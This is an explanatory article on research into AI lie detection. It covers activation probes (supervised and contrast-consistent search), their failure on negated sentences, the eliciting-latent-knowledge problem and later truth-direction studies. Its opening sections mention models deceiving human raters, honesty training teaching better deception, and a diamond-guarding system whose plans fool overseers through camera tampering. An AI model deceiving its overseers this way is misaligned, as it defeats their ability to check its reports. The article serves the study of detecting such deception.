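# "Still No Lie Detector for Language Models": Levinstein and Herrmann's critique of reading beliefs from activations, and the replies

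## The question and the two methods that were tested

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) is a paper by the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein of the University of Illinois and Daniel Herrmann of the University of California, Irvine. They tested two methods that other researchers had proposed for reading a large language model's beliefs from the numbers it computes internally. Large language models are the programs behind chatbots, and they generate text by predicting one word or piece of a word at a time. Both methods failed on simple negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Levinstein and Herrmann argued that methods of this kind would probably fail for conceptual reasons too, even if language models do have beliefs. They also argued that whether the models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

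A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. When a chatbot says something untrue, you can't tell from the text alone whether it lied or made an honest error, so a lie detector needs some independent measure of belief. Researchers still want a lie detector. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in August 2026 that a reliable one would make it harder for a model to hide things. *Did you lie*, also from 2026, found existing detectors too weak to support high-confidence claims about when models are lying.

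### Why not simply ask

Levinstein and Herrmann give several reasons why asking a model what it believes isn't enough. Models confidently generate falsehoods, so their reports about their own beliefs are no more trustworthy than their other output. There is also little reason to think that a model answers such a question by decoding an internal record of its beliefs, since it only has to produce a reasonable reply, given its training.

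That training can itself lead a model to give false answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) points out that a model trained to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions, and one trained to produce text that human raters score highly may output errors the raters can't spot. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (2026) warns that training a model to pass behavioural tests of honesty might make it better at deceiving, because the training rewards passing the test.

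We can judge what people believe partly by what they do. Someone who keeps buying shares in the S&P 500 presumably believes that it will go up, whatever they say about it. Levinstein and Herrmann thought there was much less evidence of this kind for language models, whose behaviour consists of generating text. This point has probably weakened since 2023, because a model that runs commands and edits files gives us more behaviour to interpret, though it still acts by generating text.

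The remaining difficulty is that a model can base its answer on anything the prompt includes or leaves out, so no wording can reveal what the model "really thinks" independent of context. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to a dispute in economics. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people choose differently when the same options are described differently. Some economists reply that the subjects may have taken the description itself as evidence.

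In AI safety, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people can't check the answer is called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate it with an AI system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people pick the plan whose predicted video looks best. But some plans let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the video looks fine. To predict the faked video, the system must somehow represent the tampering, and the problem is to get the system to report it.

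Suppose the developers train a "reporter" to answer questions about the vault, using cases simple enough for people to label. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator converts the system's own representation of the situation into human terms, while the human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the video. Their answers differ only where people would be fooled, so training on correctly labelled cases cannot favour the translator. If people mislabel some cases, training favours the simulator. Anyone who uses human labels to train a tool for reading a model's beliefs faces the same difficulty, which is a large part of the appeal of a method that uses no labels.

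### Activations and probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers, each of which recomputes every list. The list for one token at one layer is an activation (Levinstein and Herrmann call it an embedding). After the last layer, the model uses the final token's activation to predict the next token.

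Levinstein and Herrmann focused on decoder-only models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Meta's LLaMA series. Information flows only forwards in these models, so in "The earth is round", only the activation for "round" can draw on the whole sentence. If the model computes a judgement about the whole statement by the time it reaches the end, the activations there are the ones to examine. The test sentences all ended with a full stop, and Levinstein and Herrmann used the token just before it, after initial tests suggested that the choice made little difference.

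Which layer to use is less clear. They chose late layers, reasoning that a model would process grammar and word meaning before it assessed truth. But late layers are also close to where the model predicts the next token. A commenter on *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, the authors' forum summary of the paper, reported that the best probe on a newer model, Llama 3.3 70b, used layer 22 of 80.

Nobody can tell whether an activation encodes "true" or "false" by looking at its several thousand numbers, so researchers train a small classifier called a probe. It receives only the activation, not the text, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. The two methods differ in how they train the probe.

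### Training on labelled statements

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When its Lying*, used a supervised probe, which learns from statements people have labelled true or false. They reasoned that a model needs some internal notion of truth to predict text well. For instance, a correction is more likely to follow "The sun orbits the Earth" than "The Earth orbits the sun".

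They also explained how a model could register a statement as false and still produce it. A model generates one token at a time and cannot take any back, so a falsehood of this sort is closer to a slip than to a lie, despite the paper's title. For example, "Pluto is the" is likely to be followed by "smallest", because Pluto was once considered the smallest planet, and from there a true ending is hard to find. In March 2023, GPT-4 finished the sentence by calling Pluto the smallest dwarf planet in the solar system, when it is the second largest.

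Their dataset contains 6,084 statements on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For the first five, Azaria and Mitchell took tables of reliable information and made each false statement by swapping in a value from another row, so that "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" became "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". For scientific facts they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and their opposites, then checked the results by hand. This last set is the smallest, with 612 statements. (Levinstein and Herrmann say that every set has at least 876, which is a slip.)

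They ran the statements through OPT-6.7b, a Facebook model with 6.7 billion parameters and 32 layers, and recorded activations of 4,096 numbers each. The probe was a neural network with three layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, followed by an output layer that produces a number between 0 and 1. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each topic and averaging over three runs. Testing on a held-out topic was important because a probe that had only learned which claims about cities tend to be true would be no use on claims about animals.

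Azaria and Mitchell tried five layers, and layer 20 did best, with an average accuracy of 71%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was about 81% on cities and companies but only about 61% on animals. When they gave the model a few labelled examples and asked it to classify a statement itself, its accuracy was about 54%. A probe on the activations of BERT, an older language model, did no better, which suggests that sentence meaning alone wasn't enough for the task. The version they published in December 2023 added a second model, LLaMA 2 7b, and reported average accuracies of 71% to 83%, depending on the model.

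I'd be cautious about treating the gap in accuracy between the probe and the model's own answers as evidence of hidden knowledge. OPT-6.7b is a small model that wasn't trained to follow instructions, so its near-chance answers may reflect trouble with the task format as much as knowledge it fails to output.

### Training without labels

Burns and colleagues wanted a method that would still work where nobody can supply labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

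1. Build contrast pairs. Take a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out once with the answer "Yes" (call this x⁺) and once with the answer "No" (x⁻). A plain statement and its negation also make a pair.
2. Run both halves through the model and record the activation of the last token.
3. Normalise. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" halves from each "Yes" half, and do the same for the "No" halves. The two halves of a pair differ in their last word as well as in their truth, and this step is meant to remove the difference in wording. Burns and colleagues also rescaled the activations, though they considered this inessential.
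4. Train a probe p that maps each activation to a number between 0 and 1, adjusting it to make the loss, a measure of error, as small as possible.

Training minimises the sum of a consistency loss and a confidence loss, averaged over all pairs. The consistency loss, (1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))², is zero when the two outputs sum to one. On its own it would be useless, because a probe could score perfectly by outputting .5 for everything. So Burns and colleagues add the confidence loss, min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))², which is small only when at least one of the outputs is close to zero. This would also fail on its own, because a probe could output zero for everything.

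If a probe outputs .6 for one half of a pair and .4 for the other, the consistency loss is zero because the outputs sum to one, and the confidence loss is .4², or .16. Outputs of .99 and .01 would also give a consistency loss of zero, but they would reduce the confidence loss to .01², or .0001. Training therefore pushes the outputs towards the extremes, however uncertain the model itself may be. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that a CCS probe could at best show which statements a model believes outright, and could not measure its credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities.

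The loss does not measure truth, so replacing every output p of a consistent probe with 1 − p leaves the loss unchanged. A pair that scored .99 and .01 would then score .01 and .99. The method can therefore sort statements into two groups but does not identify which group is true. Burns and colleagues suggest that conjunctions of statements could in principle settle this without labels, but in their evaluations they tried both assignments and kept the more accurate one. Accuracy under this rule can never fall below 50%, because a probe that was right 30% of the time would count as right 70% of the time after the flip. A useless probe will typically land slightly above 50% on a finite test, so a score in the low fifties is little evidence that a probe works.

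Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, with tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. They compared CCS with the models' own answers, corrected for any bias towards one answer, and with a supervised probe, whose accuracy they treated as an upper limit.

| Model | Model's own answers | CCS | CCS trained on all datasets | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
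| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 60.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 77.1% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 62.1% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 72.7% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 84.8% | 89.8% |
| T0 | 90.5% | 77.6% | 84.8% | 90.5% |
| Mean without T0 | 67.2% | 71.2% | 71.5% | 83.7% |

The means exclude T0 because it was trained on most of the test datasets. Levinstein and Herrmann describe the accuracy as often over 80%, which is true of the better models and datasets, but the average was closer to 71%. They also draw attention to GPT-J, where accuracy reached only 62.1%. It was the study's one decoder-only model, the type they cared about.

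Two further results supported CCS. Burns and colleagues found that a probe trained on one task often worked on quite different ones. For example, a probe trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on other datasets. And when they put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, UnifiedQA's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy held up, at 83.8%. This is roughly what one would hope to see from a method that finds what a model knows regardless of what it outputs. However, a footnote reports that correctly answered questions had much the same effect on the models' behaviour, so the prefix may have confused UnifiedQA without misleading it. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that they had no test in which a model actively lied. They also noted that CCS depends on the model evaluating the truth of its input, and that it isn't clear when models do this.

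Azaria and Mitchell also objected that CCS needs two versions of every statement and training data from the same topic as the test, and that it improved on the model's own answers by only about 4 percentage points, while their probe improved on them by nearly 20. The transfer results count against the objection about topics, and the comparison of gains is shaky because the two teams used different models and data.

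### From preprint to journal

Levinstein posted *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* on the preprint archive arXiv on 30 June 2023. In their forum summary, Levinstein and Herrmann, who introduced themselves as "both philosophers, not ML people", added results for simpler, linear CCS probes. *Philosophical Studies* published the paper online in 2024 and in print in its July 2025 issue (volume 182, number 7).

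The preprint presents the experiments first and then discusses whether language models have beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann (2025) reversed this order in the journal version, so that the argument about belief gives the reason for trying to measure it. They also revised their account of why CCS failed, after Daniel Filan pointed out that normalisation had worked as intended for the linear probes.

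## The case that the probes do not find truth

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt both methods on the 60-layer LLaMA 30b and tested them on sentences containing "not". Negation is one of the simplest logical operations. Anyone who believes that the earth orbits the sun should disbelieve that it doesn't, so a probe that reads beliefs should work on both sentences.

### Supervised probes and the word "not"

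Levinstein and Herrmann began by repeating Azaria and Mitchell's experiment, adding 10,000 statements about capital cities and using activations from layers 52, 56 and 60. For each topic and layer, they kept the most accurate of ten probes. This slightly inflates the reported accuracy, but the probes did well on topics absent from their training data. Accuracy was between .694 and .882 on the original six topics and reached .973 on the capitals set, which overlaps heavily with the cities set.

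Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the statements about scientific facts and companies. Roughly half the sentences in each new set were true. They first tested probes trained only on affirmative sentences about other topics. They then trained new probes on all the affirmative sets, including the originals of the test sentences, plus the negated sentences from whichever of the two topics was not being tested.

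| Test sentences | Training data | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | Affirmative, other topics | .810 | .821 | .826 |
| Negated facts | Affirmative, other topics | .373 | .373 | .408 |
| Negated facts | All affirmative, plus 550 negated company statements | .601 | .568 | .526 |
| Companies | Affirmative, other topics | .742 | .766 | .722 |
| Negated companies | Affirmative, other topics | .431 | .460 | .555 |
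| Negated companies | All affirmative, plus negated facts | .596 | .629 | .567 |

A probe whose outputs were unrelated to truth would score about .5 on these sets. Even with only 200 sentences, guessing would produce a score as low as .373 less than once in a thousand tries. The probe's output must therefore depend on something related to truth, but with the sign reversed, and flipping its answers would give a score of .627. The company results are weaker. Guessing on 550 sentences would usually score between .46 and .54, so .431 is a clear inversion, .460 is borderline, and .555 is slightly better than chance.

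If the probes had ignored the word "not" completely, their accuracy would have fallen from about .82 on the facts to about .18 on the negations. The actual scores lie between .18 and .5, so negation did change the outputs, but too little for the probes to classify most negations correctly. (Later work traces the inversion to a second direction in activation space, along which negation swaps the positions of true and false sentences.) Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training sets but not elsewhere.

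The retrained probes did only slightly better than chance. The test was hard because the 550 negated sentences made up only about 3% of the training data. The affirmative originals may even have made the probes worse, because a probe that has learned to call "The earth orbits the sun" true may give a similar output for the negated version, which has nearly the same words. Levinstein and Herrmann accepted that training on more negations and other compound sentences would probably produce better probes. Their doubts about whether even those probes would find truth rest on a separate argument about labels.

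### CCS and the word "not"

For CCS, Levinstein and Herrmann paired each statement about a scientific fact or company with its negation. The probes in the table below are neural networks with one hidden layer of 100 units.

| Layer | Loss | Accuracy | Average output, affirmative | Average output, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | .013 | .502 | .389 | .601 |
| 56 | .003 | .568 | .990 | .012 |
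| 60 | .009 | .552 | .968 | .035 |

The training succeeded if judged by the loss alone. A probe that gave every sentence the same output could get a loss no lower than .2, by always outputting .4. But the trained probes' accuracy was close to .5, the lowest score possible for CCS.

The average outputs show how this happened at layers 56 and 60. Suppose a probe outputs .97 for every affirmative sentence and .03 for every negated one. For "The earth orbits the sun" and its negation, the outputs sum to one, so the consistency loss is zero, and the confidence loss is .03², or .0009. The probe classifies both sentences correctly. The outputs and loss are the same for "The sun orbits the earth" and its negation, but both classifications are wrong. Since about half the affirmative sentences are true, this probe, which has learned to detect "not", is right about half the time.

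Normalisation should have prevented this, because it gives the affirmative and the negated activations the same average. Levinstein and Herrmann had normalised their data, and they concluded in the preprint that the step was ineffective. In the journal version, following a correction from Daniel Filan, they restrict that conclusion to the neural-network probes. A linear probe relies on a weighted sum of the activation, and after normalisation this sum has the same average for both groups, so the linear probes could not separate affirmative from negated sentences. A network with a hidden layer can use other differences between the groups. The linear probes still found directions with a low loss and no correlation with truth.

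The small datasets may be partly to blame. Schouten and Bloem (2025) point out in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* that probing datasets often contain fewer examples than an activation has numbers, so a linear probe can fit almost any pattern. When they tested CCS on Llama 2 7b, average accuracy was 91% or more for statements about cities, comparisons and Spanish–English translations, but between 48% and 59% on COPA, a test of everyday reasoning, and RTE, a test of textual inference. So CCS can work on simple statements, but a user can't tell from a low loss whether it has worked.

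### Why correct labels may not be enough

A classifier trained on photographs of cows in fields and camels in deserts may learn to recognise grass and sand instead of the animals. The remedy is to add photographs of cows on sand. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a truth probe is much harder to fix this way, because people can only label sentences they are sure are true or false. That excludes "France is hexagonal" and claims about whether a higher minimum wage causes unemployment, yet the probe is meant to classify sentences whose truth people don't know.

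For sentences that people can label, truth nearly coincides with several other properties, such as being true and commonly believed, being true and easy to verify online, or being true or asserted in textbooks. A probe that tracked any of these would have done well on the original datasets. Mistaken labels would favour a probe for common belief, much as they favour the human simulator. For example, Azaria and Mitchell's scientific facts include the claim that humans have five senses, which is widely believed but not clearly true.

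None of these properties can explain the negation results, though. A probe for "true and commonly believed" would make mistakes only on true sentences, so it could not score below .5 on a set that is half true. A probe for "true or asserted in textbooks" would make mistakes only on false sentences, so it could not score below .5 either. To score .373, a probe has to get many true sentences and many false ones wrong, as it would if it responded mainly to whether "earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together. The experiment shows that these particular probes failed. The argument from labels is that a better probe could pass every test people can set and still be tracking something other than truth.

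The seriousness of the warning depends on what models represent. A probe would learn "true and easy to verify online" only if the model's activations encode that property at least as accessibly as they encode truth, and it isn't obvious why they would. In the journal version, Levinstein and Herrmann acknowledge that a probe might naturally find truth if the model represents it clearly enough, and call this a highly empirical question.

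### Can coherence pick out truth?

CCS needs no labels, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that coherence can't single out truth either. For any property P and any probability function Pr,

Pr(x and P(x)) + Pr(not-x or not-P(x)) = 1.

The probability that x is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that x is false or not commonly believed, equals one. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude from this that a coherence requirement cannot distinguish "true" from "true and commonly believed".

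The identity is correct, but it concerns the negation of the whole compound, whereas CCS compares the probe's output for x with its output for the sentence not-x. Take "Scandium has the atomic number 21", which is true but which few people know. A probe for "true and commonly believed" outputs 0 for this sentence, because it isn't commonly believed, and 0 for its negation, because that is false. The confidence loss is zero, but the consistency loss is (1 − 0 − 0)² = 1, so the total is five times the loss of a probe that always outputs .4. A probe for "true or commonly believed" outputs 1 for both a popular misconception and its negation, for a total loss of 2.

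So CCS training favours truth over these compounds, as long as the data include obscure facts and popular misconceptions. CCS has an advantage over supervised training here because nobody has to label those examples.

A probe that tracks "believed by most people" avoids the penalty. If most people believe a misconception, they disbelieve its negation, so the outputs are 1 and 0 and the loss is zero. Most people have no opinion about scandium, but a probe that tracks "what most people would guess" avoids the penalty even there. A probe that tracks "contains no negation" avoids it too, as the experiment showed. Adding more of the laws of probability to the loss would rule out some rivals to truth, including the presence of "not", but not the opinions of a person whose beliefs were coherent. Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion therefore still holds, although their own example doesn't support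 it.

### Any yes-or-no feature will do

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any way of sorting questions into two groups can achieve a perfect CCS loss.

Their Theorem 1 starts with an arbitrary function h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question q, and a probe with p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q). The probe's two outputs always sum to one, so its consistency loss is zero. One of them is always 0, so its confidence loss is also zero. CCS classifies a question by the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which both equal h(q), so the probe classifies the questions exactly as h does.

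Let h be 1 when "Yes" is the true and commonly believed answer to the question, and 0 otherwise. The probe outputs h for the "Yes" half of the pair and 1 − h for the "No" half. Its output for the "No" half is therefore the negation of the whole compound, "true and commonly believed", as Levinstein and Herrmann's identity requires. This closes the gap in the earlier argument, but it requires a probe that can detect which half of the pair it is given.

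A second theorem covers probes whose outputs aren't exactly 0 or 1, using a version of the confidence loss that treats outputs near 0 and near 1 alike. Replacing both of a probe's outputs with one minus their value wherever its answer differs from the desired one doesn't change the loss. So for any CCS probe and any set of answers, there is a probe that gives those answers with the same loss.

These proofs show that such probes exist, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find them and that a linear probe may not be able to express them. Because the result of training depends on the prompt, the model and the optimisation procedure, they ran experiments to see which probes it finds.

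In one experiment, they made contrast pairs from IMDb film reviews by ending the prompt with "positive" or "negative". They then added "Banana" to a random half of the reviews and "Shed" to the rest. On Chinchilla, a decoder-only model with 70 billion parameters, unsupervised methods that had classified the original reviews well now did no better than chance. Many of the CCS probes instead separated Banana from Shed with 100% accuracy, though results varied with the probe's random starting point. Such a probe gives a high output to the "positive" half of a Banana pair and the "negative" half of a Shed pair, so it satisfies the CCS loss perfectly.

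Farquhar and colleagues also tested a feature that does appear in real text, people's opinions. Their prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews and gave her opinion of each one, which was randomly positive or negative. The methods predicted Alice's opinion but not whether the review was positive. To get this result with a version of the T5 model fine-tuned to follow instructions, they had to repeat Alice's opinion several times. They also caution that the probes may not have tracked her beliefs, because a probe could get the same result by checking whether the last word of the prompt matched the word in her opinion.

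A subtler version of the experiment left out Alice's view of the text being classified. In the worked examples, she gave wrong answers whenever the text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would give on new texts about companies, but stayed fairly accurate on other topics. The other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right answer. A supervised probe worked well in all of the experiments, which suggests that the activations contained the right answer and that the unsupervised methods often picked out something else.

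Farquhar and colleagues also compared CCS with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that finds the direction along which data vary most. They applied PCA to the difference between the two activations in each pair. PCA does not use the rule that probabilities sum to one, yet its answers agreed with those of CCS more often than their accuracies alone would predict. Both methods' answers seem to depend mostly on the contrast pairs, because subtracting one activation from the other removes whatever the two have in common.

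Schouten and Bloem found a likely reason for the agreement when they trained probes with each part of the loss separately. On statements about cities, accuracy was 99% with the full loss, 98% with the confidence loss alone and 70% with the consistency loss alone. The confidence loss pushes the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot, which are the directions PCA finds. The consistency loss contributes rather little to accuracy, which is a problem for the original rationale of CCS. Burns and colleagues motivated the method by claiming that few features of a model share truth's consistency.

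### How many truth-like features are there?

Collin Burns, the CCS paper's lead author, had anticipated part of this problem in December 2022. Burns suggested that a model would consistently represent only a few truth-like features, such as what the model considers true and what a human would say. If so, researchers could find these features one by one with a method like CCS, then use a little more information to pick the right one. For instance, on questions too hard for any human, the feature for human opinion should be near 50/50, while the feature for the model's own knowledge should be confident.

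Farquhar and colleagues doubt that only a few features would pass the consistency checks. Language models can represent a great many features, and tracking the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text. Each of those sets of beliefs can be about as consistent as the model's own knowledge, so stricter checks wouldn't rule them out.

Neither side measured how many truth-like features a model keeps active at once. The Alice experiments don't settle that question, because the prompt introduced Alice and Burns had already accepted that a prompt could add a viewpoint. But CCS training favours outputs near 0 or 1, so a probe that tracks human opinion might not show the 50/50 pattern that is supposed to identify it.

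### Unsupervised elicitation since 2025

CCS is still used as a baseline. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for methods that detect a model's false or invented output, includes a CCS probe and uses labels only to decide which end of the probe's scale means "hallucination". But work on eliciting knowledge without labels has moved towards other signals.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), by a largely Anthropic team that included Burns, introduced internal coherence maximisation (ICM). ICM searches for a set of true/false labels that are mutually predictable, meaning that the model assigns each label a high probability when given all the others. It doesn't use activations. The search starts from a few random labels, adds or revises one at a time, and repairs simple contradictions, such as two different answers to one maths problem both being labelled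 true. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Human-made labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

ICM achieved far better results than CCS ever did on the same tasks, though the comparison favours ICM because it retrains the model, while CCS only fits a linear probe. Wen and colleagues attribute most of ICM's success to mutual predictability, and found that removing the consistency checks often did little harm to the best results. They also built a task on which they expected ICM to fail, in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model had not learned to associate good poems with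 mentions of the sun.

Others have since found reasons to be cautious about these numbers. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues almost matched training on correct labels for GSM8K and Alpaca simply by fine-tuning the model on its own answers after making them consistent. When they ran the published ICM code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. They also noticed that the consistency rule for TruthfulQA used the correct answers, which may have inflated the score.

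*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, a theoretical paper from 2026, offers an explanation of why such methods work. It equates the coherence of a set of answers with how briefly they can be described using the pretrained model, so maximising coherence favours answers to which the model already assigns high probability. If that is right, a common misconception could be just as coherent as the truth.

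In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested that kind of failure on Llama 3.1 models. They compared CCS, PCA, several prompting methods and a supervised probe trained on easy number comparisons. They left out ICM itself but included a prompting method that has similar accuracy and needs less compute. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two maths solutions, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods.

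They also used statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, labeled separately for accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, every method except combinations of many PCA probes gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. The supervised probe also failed, so having a few easy labels did not solve the problem. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed in practice, because people would rely on these methods mainly where they have no correct answers to check against.

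## The reply that models carry a general truth signal

Levinstein and Herrmann's probes may have failed on negations even though the model represented truth. The probes may have been trained on the wrong sentences, or on activations from the wrong layer or token.

Azaria and Mitchell had expected such a representation because it would help a model predict text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) reports this happening in a one-layer toy model. The model learned to separate true statements from false ones linearly after training on data in which true statements tended to appear alongside other true ones, and false statements alongside other false ones.

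### Simpler statements, different activations

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, considered the earlier datasets confusing and built simpler ones from fixed templates, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They wanted statements the models would almost certainly get right, so that gaps in a model's knowledge couldn't explain a probe's failure.

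To decide which activations to use, Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and asked whether it was true. They then replaced its activations, one at a time, with those from the same prompt about Toronto. Some of the replacements that pushed the answer towards "true" were on the statement's last word and full stop. Marks and Tegmark used the full stop, at layer 15 for this model, whereas Levinstein and Herrmann had used the last word in late layers. The choice can matter because activations on the last word sometimes varied mainly with the word itself, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true.

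In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements about cities separated along one direction, and their negated versions separated along the opposite direction. The two directions became roughly perpendicular in subsequent layers and eventually aligned. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers represent something like "close association". Beijing and China are closely associated whether or not the sentence contains "not", so association correlates with truth in affirmative sentences and with falsehood in negated ones.

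If so, training on both kinds of sentence should stop a probe from relying on association. Adding negated statements about cities to the training data improved accuracy on negated statements about Spanish words. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on "larger than" and "smaller than" number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on Spanish translations.

The probes weren't simply detecting plausible text either. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country, though it makes the sentence false. For negated translations, the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability the model assigned it was −.89. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets like this.

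Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses the directions that probes find. They asked it to label Spanish translations TRUE or FALSE, and added a truth direction to the activations at the end of each false statement, or subtracted it for true ones. They scaled the direction so that adding it would move the average false statement to the average true one. A score of 0 means no effect, and a score of 1 means that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or labelled true statements FALSE as confidently as it normally labels false ones.

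| How they found the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between average true and false activations, cities and negations | .85 | .97 | .81 | .95 |
| Logistic regression, same data | .33 | .52 | .61 | 1.00 |
| CCS, same data | .31 | .73 | .55 | .96 |
| Difference between average likely and unlikely activations, non-factual text | .70 | .54 | .68 | .27 |

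The first row is good evidence that the model uses something the probe found, since the direction came from statements about cities and also worked on statements about Spanish words. The last row makes it less clear what the model is using, because a direction for likely text also had a large effect, and truth and probability have a correlation of .95 for affirmative translations. Running the intervention on negated translations would have separated truth from probability better. Marks and Tegmark also accept that their uncontroversial statements can't distinguish truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable", so their results don't affect the argument from labels.

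### Two directions instead of one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler tried to explain the negation failure in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They found that true and false statements separate along two directions. Along the general direction, t_G, true statements are on one side and false ones on the other, whether or not they are negated. Along the second, t_P, the sides swap for negated statements.

Which side of t_P a sentence falls on therefore depends on whether it would be true without the "not", which is close to Marks and Tegmark's "association". The two directions always classify affirmative sentences the same way, so a probe trained only on those sentences can't distinguish the directions and will usually learn a mixture of them.

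Suppose t_G and t_P are at right angles and have squared lengths 1 and 2. Ignoring its other components, the activation is g·t_G + h·t_P, where g is +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and h is +1 if the sentence would be true without "not" and −1 if it wouldn't. A probe along t_G + t_P then gives the score g + 2h.

| Sentence | g | h | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The earth orbits the sun (true) | +1 | +1 | +3 |
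| The sun orbits the earth (false) | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| The sun doesn't orbit the earth (true) | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| The earth doesn't orbit the sun (false) | −1 | +1 | +1 |

The probe classifies every affirmative sentence correctly and every negated one wrongly. This happens whenever t_P is longer than t_G. If t_P is shorter, the probe still classifies negated sentences correctly but separates the true ones from the false ones less well. A probe along t_G alone classifies all four sentences correctly.

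The same arithmetic may explain why adding negated sentences to the training data helped Levinstein and Herrmann so little. If a fraction f of the training sentences are negated, the difference between the average true and false activations points along t_G + (1 − 2f)t_P, and a true negation scores 4f − 1. In the toy case, the inversion therefore disappears only when more than a quarter of the training sentences are negated. In Levinstein and Herrmann's training data, about 3% were, though their neural networks did somewhat better than this calculation predicts.

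The two directions don't explain why CCS failed, though. A statement and its negation have opposite values of g but the same value of h. CCS requires opposite outputs for the two, so it should favour t_G.

A real model can come close to the toy case. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) found that the truth directions for affirmative and negated sentences in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, had a cosine of −.415, compared with −.33 in the toy case. Vicidomini reports accuracy as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so .5 is chance and 0 is a perfect inversion. The affirmative direction scored .981 on affirmative sentences but .079 on negated ones, while t_G scored .954 on the negated ones.

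Bürger and colleagues found the two directions in several models, including Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B, and used them to build a detector. It separated simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. They also tested it on 52 more realistic scenarios in which the model itself produced the lie. The forum summary of *Truth is Universal* gives 95% accuracy on these, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for CCS. Bürger and colleagues' conference slides give 93.8% for the detector.

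This is the best evidence that a probe can overcome the negation problem and still detect lies, but it doesn't show that t_G is a single feature of the model. A reader of the summary asked whether t_G might be a combination of other features that would stop occurring together in new kinds of text, and Bürger agreed that the experiments couldn't rule this out.

### Does the inversion go away in later layers?

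In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onward, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities was almost perfect on other affirmative statements. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, then recovered in the middle layers.

The share of truth-related variance that each direction accounted for changed across layers. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each accounted for about 33%. By layer 16, t_G accounted for more than t_P. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a transitional stage in the computation, not a universal property of truth directions.

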